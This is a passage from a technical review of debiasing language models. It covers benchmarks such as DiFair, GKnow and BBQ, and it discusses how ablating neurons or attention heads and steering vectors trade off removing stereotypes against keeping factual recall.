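| The same edit applied to random components | Any edit of this size would have done the same |
| Prompts that played no part in the search | The components matter only for the prompts used to find them |

Many debiasing studies have relied on the first test alone. StereoSet, a widely used benchmark, has a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated completion for each sentence, and a model counts as unbiased if it prefers the first two equally often. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023) point out in *DiFair* that a model could reach this balance by being extremely stereotyped on half the sentences and extremely anti-stereotyped on the rest.

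Their own benchmark has 1,522 sentences that give no clue to a person's gender and 984 that do. For each sentence, they take the difference between the probabilities of the likeliest masculine and the likeliest feminine word. The gender-specific score (GSS) is the average size of this difference where there is a clue. The gender-neutral score (GNS) is 1 minus the average where there is none. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

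$$\text{GIS} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{GSS} \cdot \text{GNS}}{\text{GSS} + \text{GNS}}$$

A model that guesses at random is perfectly neutral but scores 0 overall. In practice, the model with the best neutral score, 95.7 out of 100, showed a similar pattern, scoring only 25.3 on the gender-specific sentences and 40.0 overall. A human annotator scored 93.9 overall. Compressed versions of two models also looked much fairer than the originals, but they were worse at filling in any gendered word, and when both words are improbable, the difference between their probabilities is small.

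DiFair's formula uses only the size of the difference, not its sign, so a model that confidently writes "he" for a sister would get a high gender-specific score. A test of related recall should therefore specify the correct answer.

### GKnow

GKnow, the benchmark that Veloso and Schütze built, crosses five kinds of subject with the same five kinds of answer: pronouns, explicit gender words such as "woman", names, factually gendered nouns and stereotyped terms. Excluding pairs of the same kind leaves 20 sets of prompts. For example, "Mary is nice, isn't" calls for "she", and "The nurse identifies as" tests for "female". A prompt counts as stereotyped if either its subject or its answer is a stereotyped term, as in "The sister is a [nurse]". The stereotyped terms are 40 occupations and 62 adjectives.

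The full benchmark has 91,490 prompts. Veloso and Schütze used 6,294 to search for components and another 698 for testing. They studied two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. They focused on predictions of pronouns and explicit gender words because both models assigned probabilities well below 1% to the expected names, nouns and occupations.

Veloso and Schütze first used EAP-IG to find, for each set, the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour. The circuits for stereotyped and factual gender overlapped heavily. But overlap doesn't reliably show whether one circuit can do another's task. In the GPT-2 experiments of Hanna and colleagues, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category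 task. Veloso and Schütze therefore also ran each circuit on the other sets. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from a stereotyped subject fully reproduced the model's behaviour when the subject was a pronoun, with a faithfulness of 1.0. Circuits for factually gendered nouns also did well on stereotyped subjects.

This is good evidence that the model uses many of the same components for both, but the design probably overstates the overlap somewhat. The corrupted prompts generally replaced a female subject with a male word such as "man", whether the subject was "nurse" or "sister". During the faithfulness check, the edges outside the circuit carry the signal from "man", so to keep "she" as the answer, even the nurse circuit may need edges that mainly carry factual gender. The tasks compared were also all about gender, so it is hard to say how much lower faithfulness would have been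 with an equally large circuit for an unrelated task.

The neuron experiments avoid this problem because they do not use corrupted prompts. Veloso and Schütze scored each MLP neuron by scaling its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and averaging the gradient of the expected answer's probability. They selected the highest-scoring neurons on stereotyped gender prompts, as someone trying to remove the bias would, then set those neurons to zero or to their average value. The table shows the results for 50 neurons. Each cell gives the shares of the expected answer, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they" or "person". These add up to 100, so they describe the balance among these candidates rather than probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

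| Model and edit | Stereotyped prompts (expected / opposite / neutral) | Factual prompts (expected / opposite / neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, unedited | 67.7 / 28.9 / 3.4 | 91.5 / 7.2 / 1.3 |
| Llama, 50 neurons set to zero | 47.0 / 23.8 / 29.2 | 79.9 / 12.4 / 7.8 |
| Llama, 50 neurons set to average | 61.5 / 31.2 / 7.3 | 88.2 / 9.7 / 2.1 |
| Olmo, unedited | 63.7 / 26.6 / 9.7 | 90.1 / 8.0 / 2.0 |
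| Olmo, 50 neurons set to average | 49.8 / 32.8 / 17.5 | 57.5 / 25.0 / 17.5 |

In Llama, zeroing reduced the expected answer on stereotyped prompts by more than 20 points, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred that answer dropped from 79% to 53%. It also caused a fall of nearly 12 points on the factual sister sentences, where the share of prompts on which the model preferred the right answer dropped from 100% to about 90%. On a benchmark made up only of stereotyped prompts, the edit would look like a success because the factual loss would not be measured. In Olmo, the edit damaged factual gender more than twice as much as the stereotype it was meant to remove.

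Even the apparent success is mostly a shift towards neutral words. Without those words, the stereotyped gender's average share in Llama fell only from 70% to 66%, while the correct gender's share on factual prompts fell from 93% to 87%. A developer may well want the model to use "they" for a nurse, but the edit hardly changed which gender the model associated with the job.

StereoSet gave little warning, since the same zeroing lowered the probability of its stereotyped completions from 65.3 to 62.6, which was in the desired direction but not statistically significant. DiFair was more informative. In sentences that specified a gender, zeroing just 10 neurons in Llama significantly reduced the gap between masculine and feminine words, from 45.6 to 40.3. The reduction was not significant in sentences that didn't specify one.

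Two controls strengthen the case for entanglement. Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama changed the expected answer's share by no more than 0.02 points, so the damage was not a general effect of removing neurons. Veloso and Schütze also zeroed 50 neurons that ranked highly only on stereotyped prompts. If the model stored stereotypes separately at this level, zeroing these neurons should have reduced the bias without affecting factual gender. Instead, the stereotyped answer's share rose by 0.3 points and none of the model's preferences changed, so the bias came from the shared neurons.

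GKnow's metrics do not include loss on ordinary text, but one check suggests wider damage. Zeroing five neurons in Olmo reduced the number of personal pronouns among the ten most likely continuations of stereotyped pronoun prompts from 308 to 130. The number of base-form verbs, which don't belong after "isn't", rose from 232 to 344.

These results are strong evidence against zeroing neurons based on a stereotype score alone, but they do not show that the two kinds of gender are inseparable throughout the models. The shared neurons that Veloso and Schütze list as interpretable are in layers 23 to 31, near the end of both models, where some sharing is unavoidable. One of them, in Olmo's last layer, suppresses "she", "her" and "woman" and matters for subjects of several kinds. The list may not be representative, because Veloso and Schütze identified these neurons by projecting their outputs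 onto the vocabulary, which works best in late layers. Earlier neurons, or finer components such as SAE features, might separate the two kinds of gender better.

### Removed or only hidden

An edit can pass all five tests and still leave the bias inside the model. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found this in word embeddings, the fixed vectors that language software used before transformers became standard. One popular debiasing method removed the "she"-to-"he" direction from the vectors of words that should be neutral. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because removing one direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged.

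Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that were most biased before debiasing and grouped them into two clusters using their debiased vectors. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. A program that screens CVs could therefore still learn to treat typically female terms alike, even if none of their vectors was close to the vector for "she".

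For a transformer, the finding shows that removing one direction may not remove the information. It doesn't show that later layers would use what remains, because information can be decodable without being necessary for the model's output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that, after unlearning, the last stage of a model can stop expressing a concept that earlier hidden states still encode. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests for remaining information more directly. In image classifiers that have unlearned a category, it restores the SAE features that used to represent that category. If the classifier recognises the category again, the unlearning had only suppressed those features.

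In small networks studied by Samanta and colleagues, restoring the constant offset added to the output for an unwanted property recovered much, but not all, of the networks' ability to detect that property. The offset is a single number, and the internal representation stayed fixed. Across 100 networks, restoring it raised the average AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. AUROC is the probability that an input with the property scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that had the property.

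Their control is useful for any recovery test. A different change to the output also made the output large again, but mainly on inputs that lacked the property, with an AUROC of 0.159. For gender, an intervention that brings back "she" after "nurse" shows a hidden stereotype only if it does not also bring back "she" after every other noun.

A failed recovery does not prove deletion either. When Samanta and colleagues let training change the internal representation too, restoring the offset no longer worked and simple linear probes performed close to chance. A more flexible classifier still detected the property, with an AUROC of about 0.72, but adding a little noise prevented this. Adding a layer also made recovery much weaker, at 0.538. The experiments show that a property's absence from the output is poor evidence of its removal, but they can't show how often edits to a large language model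 leave a recoverable bias.

All these methods test a limited number of inputs. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, instead prove that an edit removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a stated region. They also prove that no fixed procedure can guarantee removal by querying a model a finite number of times. The proof places a narrow spike between the tested inputs, where the skill survives even though the edited model behaves perfectly on every tested input. In a demonstration with two input variables, a constructed edit passed 40,401 tests before a solver found an input on which the skill still worked. Ordinary training produced three similar cases in 160 small networks, though the surviving regions covered less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space.

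The proofs can detect damage that accuracy scores miss. In one small transformer, removing an attention head and three neurons provably eliminated the first skill and preserved the second. The model still gave the right answers when using the second skill, but the amount of input noise that skill could provably withstand fell from 0.034 to 0.013. In the same model, no strength of steering removed the first skill without breaking the second.

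These guarantees are far from covering a model like Llama. The largest network certified was a two-layer transformer with activations of 64 numbers. For removal, the proof covers changes to the input embeddings of up to about 0.009, but replacing a single token moves an embedding by at least 2.94, more than 300 times as far. A guarantee around "nurse" would therefore not extend to "receptionist". The method also requires an exact definition of the skill. "After 'sister', prefer 'she' to 'he'" and a limit on the gap between the two pronouns after "nurse" are both exact enough. But even if that limit were proved, the model could still describe nurses as gentle and engineers as logical.

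## Removing whole attention heads

The simplest way to edit a transformer's attention is to switch off the heads that contribute most to a bias. This requires no retraining and usually takes four steps:

1. Score every head by its contribution to the bias on a set of prompts.
2. Choose the $k$ heads with the highest scores.
3. Replace their outputs, at every token of every input, with a value that carries no information about that input.
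4. Measure the bias, related recall and general performance again.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, scored heads with gradients. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a mask $m_h$, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 once the head is gone, and calculated

$$b_h = \frac{\partial\,|\text{SEAT}|}{\partial m_h}$$

SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, measures whether the model's vectors for female-stereotyped words lie closer to words like "she" than its vectors for male-stereotyped words do. A score of 0 means no difference. If $b_h$ is positive, turning the head down slightly would reduce the bias. Using $b_h$ to predict the effect of removing the head extrapolates from a small change, as edge attribution patching does, so step 4 has to confirm the result. *BiasGym* (2025) instead scores each head by how much its output favours the biased answer over an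 unbiased one, then zeroes the heads that favour the biased answer.

### Choosing the replacement value

Step 3 leaves open what to put in the head's place, and each option answers a different question.

| Method | The head's output becomes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What happens if the head writes nothing at all? |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of inputs | How much do the differences in its output between inputs matter? |
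| Resample ablation | Its output on another input, chosen at random | What happens if the head carries information about the wrong input? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that minimises the loss | How well can the rest of the model do without the head's information? |

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm a model. *Deletion* removes information that later layers need. *Spoofing* adds misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training. All four methods delete everything the head had to contribute about the input, so any difference in the damage they do must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum by using the constant

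$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; L\big(M_h(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of inputs, $M(x)$ is the original model's prediction, and $M_h(x,a)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation raised the loss 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. On this task, most of the damage measured with the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value rather than the loss of the component.

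For debiasing, the choice of inputs to average matters as much as the choice of method. Suppose a head writes gender with a strength of 2 for "nurse", −2 for "pilot", 3 for "sister" and −3 for "brother". Replacing its output with the average over all four, which is 0, removes both the stereotypes and the facts. The average over nurse sentences alone is 2, so the edited head would still push towards "she" after "nurse" and would now do the same after "pilot" and "brother". Optimal ablation uses a constant chosen to keep predictions close to the original model's, so fitting it to nurse sentences would also preserve the stereotype. A developer should fit it to text where the model's behaviour should stay the same.

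Zero ablation avoids the choice of inputs, but it isn't neutral either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Take a component whose activation is $a$ on one input and $a'$ on an opposite input, with midpoint $m$. Replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the opposite input's value. If a neuron's activation is 3 after "nurse" and 1 after "pilot", zeroing it on the nurse sentence gives a dose of −2, which is past the value for "pilot". When a neuron is zeroed, the experimenter doesn't choose the dose, and it varies from one pair of inputs to the next.

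In at least one case, an apparent link between a head and a feature seems to have come from the value used to replace the head's output. A small 2026 experiment on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B looked for the attention head behind an SAE feature that activates when a word or phrase repeats. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activation by 57%. Replacing the same head's output with its average (mean ablation) raised the activation by 7%, and mean-ablating any other head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%. Removing a different head cut a second feature's activation by about 30% with either method.

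This result comes from a single model and layer, and replacing the head's output with its mean may not give the right answer. The mean was taken over the same 2,000 test sequences, all of which ended in a repeated token. If the head wrote a similar "this is a repeat" signal in all of them, the mean would contain that signal and the feature would stay active. Testing with a mean taken over ordinary text would help settle this. Until someone does, a head-feature link that appears under only one type of replacement is weak evidence for editing that head.

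### Tests on stereotypes

Yang and colleagues applied their scores to BERT-base, an early language model that fills in missing words. Of its 144 heads, 45 had a positive bias score. The table shows the results of zeroing different sets of heads. Pseudo-perplexity is a version of perplexity for models like BERT, and lower is better.

| Heads removed | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
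| 3 with the highest bias scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| 3 with the most negative scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Removing three heads reduced the bias by about a tenth and did little harm to the model. Removing the other 42 did not reduce the bias further and made the model much worse at predicting text. Removing 45 random heads did about as much harm, so the harm seems to depend on how many heads are removed rather than on anything special about the biased ones.

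Yang and colleagues used SEAT both to choose the heads and to judge the result, so they also tried a measure based on the probabilities of "he" and "she". On this measure, removing the top 10 heads lowered the association of women with arts rather than mathematics from 1.23 to 0.86, but left their association with family rather than careers at 1.39. Removing all 45 raised the family association to 1.57. They did not test recall of factual gender.

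Results on newer models are weaker. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) studied GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. D'Souza trained a probe to tell stereotyped sentences from anti-stereotyped ones using the outputs of all the attention heads, then estimated how much each head contributed to the probe's accuracy. Without roughly the top 20% of heads, the probe did no better than chance. But this experiment removed heads only from the probe's input, so it doesn't show what the model would write without them.

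To test that, D'Souza zeroed about 400 individual values inside the outputs of the top heads while the model ran. The share of StereoSet sentences on which the model preferred the stereotype, ideally 50%, fell from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2 and from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama. D'Souza attributes the small effect to redundancy, since many other components could carry the same information. The probe may also have been a poor guide. In GPT-2, a probe that saw only the word embeddings was just as accurate, at 73%. StereoSet's sentence pairs contrast words such as "dirty" and "clean", so a probe can do fairly well by recognising unpleasant words, whether or not the model associates them with a particular group.

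The most encouraging result comes from CLIP, an image model that matches pictures to text descriptions. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used one version of CLIP to sort 25,416 photographs into 42 occupations. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predicted occupation is unrelated to gender among people who do the same job, and 1 if the relationship is as strong as possible. To find candidate heads, they compared each head's output with CLIP's text vectors for occupations and for demographic groups.

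Mean-ablating four of the 384 heads lowered gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%. In ten trials with random heads from the same layers, bias stayed at 0.381 on average and accuracy fell slightly. The effect was much larger for doctors than on average. The original model classified 78.2% of female doctors as nurses and only 13.4% as doctors. The edited model classified 55.3% as nurses and 29.6% as doctors, while the results for male doctors barely changed. One head in the last layer accounted for most of the improvement.

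However, accuracy on actual nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points. The model had been using gender as a shortcut for recognising nurses, and the edit removed it without supplying a better cue. Yasser and colleagues therefore present mean ablation as a way to diagnose bias rather than remove it.

Age bias was harder to locate. Removing three candidate heads lowered it only from 0.224 to 0.222, and slightly increased it for security guards, the occupation with the largest gap between age groups. Age bias may be spread over more heads, or the scoring method may work less well for it. The head that mattered most for gender also ranked highly for age. Removing it alone increased the age bias for guards from 0.238 to 0.252, which a developer who checked only gender would have missed.

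The way the heads were chosen also makes the gender result look somewhat better than it is. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds and kept the one that reduced bias the most without lowering accuracy. They measured both on the same photographs they used to report the results. They argue that the random control guards against circularity. It shows that removing four random late heads isn't enough, but it compares the best result of a search with the average of ten random draws. A fairer control would run the same search on shuffled head scores. Choosing the thresholds on half of the photographs and reporting results on the other half would be better still.

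### Induction heads and the preference for the next item

None of these studies measured a bias alongside a recall ability known to depend on the same heads. *Induction heads* are the clearest example of heads that contribute to both. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that came after it. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head helps the model predict "B". This helps models copy sequences from their prompts, but it can also bias them toward the next item in a list when nothing in the prompt calls for it.

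Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. To find induction heads, they showed each model 1,000 tokens twice and recorded how strongly each head attended, during the second copy, to the token that had followed the current token in the first copy. To measure the preference, they used a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle, and recorded the probability of the word that had come next in the list. They averaged this over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out the effects of word meanings.

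The experiments removed heads in order of induction score by blocking their attention. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, the next word's probability fell from 0.043 with one head removed to 0.014 with 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads with low induction scores instead raised it to 0.069. The random control was less clear in the base version of Gemma 2 9B, where removing 100 induction heads cut the probability from 0.071 to 0.002, but removing 100 random heads also cut it to 0.005. A milder edit, which made each induction head attend equally to the whole sequence, reduced the preference less than removing the heads did.

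In the related recall task, the models had to repeat a list of 14 letters in order, after seeing nine other lists and their copies. Bajaj and colleagues recorded how often the models moved correctly from one letter to the next. This table gives both measures for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B.

| Heads removed | Next-item preference, induction heads removed | Ordered recall, induction heads removed | Ordered recall, random heads removed |
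|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0042 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.0014 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Removing 10 heads reduced the preference by two thirds and left ordered recall perfect. Removing 50 almost eliminated both the preference and the ability to repeat a list. A moderate edit therefore seems possible in this model, although the two tasks are not equally demanding. The recall prompt contains many examples of copying, which may sustain recall after a few heads are lost, whereas the preference was weak to begin with. At 100 heads the random control collapsed as well, so the last row provides little evidence about induction heads in particular.

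Other models had no such window. In the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, removing 10 induction heads lowered ordered recall to 0.75 and 0.80, while removing random heads left it at 0.95 in both. The instruction-tuned Llama had almost no next-item preference, so removing induction heads would bring no benefit, and removing 50 of them cut ordered recall from 0.98 to 0.28, compared with 0.90 for random heads. The number of heads that one can safely remove therefore has to be found separately for each model, by measuring both next-item preference and ordered recall.

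### Compensation by later layers

Removing heads can also have less effect than their contributions suggest, because other components compensate for part of the loss, an effect called *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer during factual recall caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many individual heads in later layers, though the repair was imperfect.

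Other heads can compensate for a removed head and hide most of its importance. In GPT-2 small, three "name-mover" heads copy the right name to the output on the Mary-and-John task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the right name normally leads the other by 2.57 logits, and that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

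An ordinary search would overlook such backups, since removing one of them from the intact model has little effect. Gong and colleagues find them by measuring each head's effect twice, before and after removing the main set $S$, and ranking heads by the growth:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, with } S \text{ already gone}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed from the intact model})$$

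$\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's predictions. This score separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When a different set of three heads that did similar damage was removed first, the AUROC dropped to about 0.40, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace. For gender, a developer could remove the highest-scoring heads and then repeat the search on nurse prompts to see which heads have taken over. Repeating the search on sister prompts would show whether those heads also support the fact.

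Some of the compensation comes from *copy-suppression* heads, which lower the score of a token that the model is already about to predict. When the heads that promoted the token are removed, the copy-suppression heads suppress it less, so its score falls less than expected. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation on the Mary-and-John task to two such heads.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this kind of release explains self-repair more generally. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they changed the one or two neurons that contributed most to a true-or-false answer by different doses, then measured the effect of 81 other directions downstream. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the dose, whereas emergency backups would have done nothing until the main signal fell below some level. Of the 68, 52 had been opposing the main signal. The straight-line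 fits also predicted responses at held-out doses, explaining 65–91% of the variation depending on the model.

That is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for true-or-false answers. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, so the rule may not hold for every backup head. If compensation is proportional, one could estimate it from a partial edit before removing a head completely.

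Compensation also seems to weaken as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed name-retrieving heads from six Pythia models, which share the same training data in the same order. They split the outcome into

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads to the right name's lead, and $H$ is the fall in that lead at the output. $R$ is the part restored by weaker copy suppression, $B$ is the part restored by the other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final rescaling. For a direct loss of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55, so the right name's lead ended up slightly larger than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the loss remained. Copy suppression was also far stronger in the smaller model when intact, at 1.1 logits against 0.2, so there was more of it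 to weaken.

These experiments used names copied from the prompt, and no one has shown that stereotypes behave the same way. If they do, a failure to debias a small model by removing heads would be weak evidence about larger ones. Both of D'Souza's models are small enough for strong repair, which could partly explain why the edits had so little effect. Weaker repair in a large model would help the edit remove the stereotype, but it would also leave related recall less protected.

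### Redundancy across heads

Even without compensation, the heads with the highest scores may produce only part of the behavior. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped GPT-2 small's heads by how well the directions each head writes to match those that later heads read from. One group of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads. Wang measured in-context copying by showing the model 128 random tokens twice and recording how much better it predicted the second copy. Replacing the outputs of the five induction heads with their averages over ordinary text removed 60.8% of this advantage. Doing the same to the whole group removed 94.7%, while doing it to random groups of the same size from the same layers removed a median of 1.9%.

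Most of the other 25 heads had almost no effect on their own, so a ranking of single heads would have missed them. But the group makes up a fifth of the model's heads and includes two of the three name movers. Removing the whole group to eliminate a preference for the next item would probably also damage the model's ability to supply the right name.

The same problem can arise inside a single head, which is why Jahan subtracts only part of a head's output.

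## Steering along a single direction

Steering avoids the search for the right heads that subtracting part of a head's output still requires. The experimenter estimates one direction that represents the bias and changes the residual stream along it, regardless of which heads and MLPs wrote there. This makes redundant heads less of a problem, but the edit also changes anything else that lies partly along the same direction.

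### Estimating the direction

The usual estimate is a *difference in means*. The experimenter collects $N$ pairs of inputs, in which one member shows the bias and the other doesn't (or shows the opposite bias), and averages the difference between their activations at one layer and token:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Averaging cancels differences that vary randomly from pair to pair, but any difference that has the same direction in most pairs stays in $d$, even if it is unrelated to the bias.

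In the two-direction example, a nurse sentence has $b = 2$ and a pilot sentence has $b = -2$, so their difference is $4u$, exactly along the bias direction. If the experimenter adds an equal number of sister sentences to the nurse side and brother sentences ($r = -3$) to the pilot side, the difference between the two averages becomes $2u + 3v$. Projecting out this direction removes less of the bias and more of the recall than projecting out $u$ alone. It lowers the recall reading of the plain sister sentence from 3 to 0.47, whereas projecting out $u$ would leave 2.25, by the $\sin^2\theta$ rule. It also leaves the nurse sentence with a bias reading of 0.71 instead of 0.

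Even nurse and pilot sentences differ in more than gender, since one is about hospitals and the other about aircraft. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length among the things that a difference in means can pick up. It can also pick up the answer format. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. The model answered "contradiction" in almost all of its successes and "entailment" in its failures, so the difference between the two groups mostly captured a preference for one label over the other. Steering with the first principal component of the activations (the direction along which they vary most) did not help, and it cut accuracy on true entailments to 44.2%.

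Matching the pairs more closely requires deciding which differences belong to the bias. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) builds pairs of data records in two ways. One changes only the sensitive attribute, and the other also has a language model change the features that the attribute would plausibly affect. The extra changes make the records more realistic, but the direction then also includes the differences in those features.

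Where one reads the activations also matters. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the intervention fixed in three models and varied only the source text and token position. Average steering success ranged from 0.198, when they averaged activations over a finished answer, to 0.476, when they read them at the last token of the prompt. Their tasks involved mentioning a topic or adopting a style, so the result may not carry over to bias. If it does, reading the activation at the end of "The nurse is nice, isn't" should work better than reading it from a sentence that already contains "she".

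### What a direction from BBQ contains

Much of the work on steering against stereotypes uses BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. One item says that a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old had a meeting scheduled and asks who forgot about it. The options are the two people and "cannot be determined", which is correct in the ambiguous half of the benchmark. In the disambiguated half, the text gives the answer, so these questions test a kind of related recall, the ability to retrieve a stated fact about a person from the prompt.

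Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show that BBQ's score for ambiguous questions is a product of two quantities:

$$s_{\text{amb}} = c\,(2p - 1)$$

Here $c$ is the share of questions on which the model names someone, and $p$ is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. An edit can lower this score by making the model answer "cannot be determined" more often, without changing whom it names when it does name someone. The score for disambiguated questions excludes "cannot be determined" answers, so it has no factor of $c$.

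Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the difference in means between stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers lowered the ambiguous score in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average. The disambiguated score fell in only eight, by 0.020 on average. For religion, the ambiguous score barely moved, from 0.075 to 0.072, but the share of questions on which the model named someone fell from 85% to 49%. The score is that share multiplied by $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the fraction of those answers that follow the stereotype. $2p - 1$ must therefore have risen from 0.09 to 0.15, so the model named people less often but followed the stereotype more often when it did. In a separate check on 1,500 disambiguated questions, 20.8% of answers switched to "cannot be determined", which is always wrong on such questions.

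Steering can do more than suppress answers. For socioeconomic status, the fall in answering alone would have lowered the score from 0.37 to about 0.23, but the score fell to 0.02. The answer rate explained more than half of the change in score in 17% of the 99 configurations. The edit was also much stronger than ordinary projection, which subtracts the activation's component along the direction once. This edit subtracted eight times that component, which reversed it and made it seven times as large.

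On age questions, adding a fixed multiple of the same direction worked better than this scaled projection. Among answers that named someone, it lowered the stereotyped share from 51.5% to 48.9%, with almost no change in how often the model answered. The scaled projection raised that share to 55.2%. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

Li, Song and colleagues also used gradients to find the direction that most changes the gap between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers. This direction was almost perpendicular to the difference in means (cosine −0.016). In a matched test, it changed the model's preference four times as much as the difference in means did and distorted the model's answer rate one-fourteenth as much. They had also removed the part of the gradient direction that affects the "cannot be determined" answer, but gradient directions without that step did about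 as well. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from targeting the choice between the two people rather than from protecting the "cannot be determined" answer.

### Subtracting a fixed vector everywhere

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, steered Mistral 7B against eight kinds of bias, using one fixed vector for each. For each vector, they made 300 pairs from BBQ questions, and the two members of a pair differed only in the answer letter. Each vector was the first principal component of the differences rather than their mean. They chose between layers 13 and 14, where a simple classifier could first distinguish the two sides well, and tuned the steering strength on separate questions.

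The table compares steering with three alternatives. Self-Debias has the model check its own candidate answers for bias, and fine-tuning used the same BBQ data as the vectors. CLEAR-Bias tests whether a model avoids stereotypes under adversarial prompts, and MMLU tests general knowledge. Scores on the three bias benchmarks are averages over the kinds of bias tested, and higher is better throughout.

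| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 52.1 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 50.7 |
| Prompt asking for fairness | 61.1 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias | 55.4 | 70.1 | – | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 65.0 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 46.8 |

Steering gained 12.8 points on BBQ and lost 3.9 on MMLU, the smallest loss of any method. Fine-tuning left MMLU accuracy barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it was a weak baseline. Results varied by kind of bias. Accuracy on age questions rose from 40.5% to 67.3%, but the religion vector gained only 6.8 points on BBQ and lowered the StereoSet score from 87.6 to 83.5.

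The BBQ gain, from 52% to 65%, is hard to interpret because Siddique and colleagues combine ambiguous and disambiguated questions in one score. A model that always answered "cannot be determined" would score about 50%, so the steered model must still get some disambiguated questions right. But it could have become worse at reading answers from the text. The overall scores would be the same if accuracy rose from 40% to 80% on ambiguous questions and fell from 64% to 50% on disambiguated ones. The improvement on CLEAR-Bias is better evidence of a broader change, since those questions were not used to make the vectors. The small gain on StereoSet, where the model compares sentences instead of choosing an answer, suggests that the change is partly specific to question answering.

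### Subtracting it only when a detector fires

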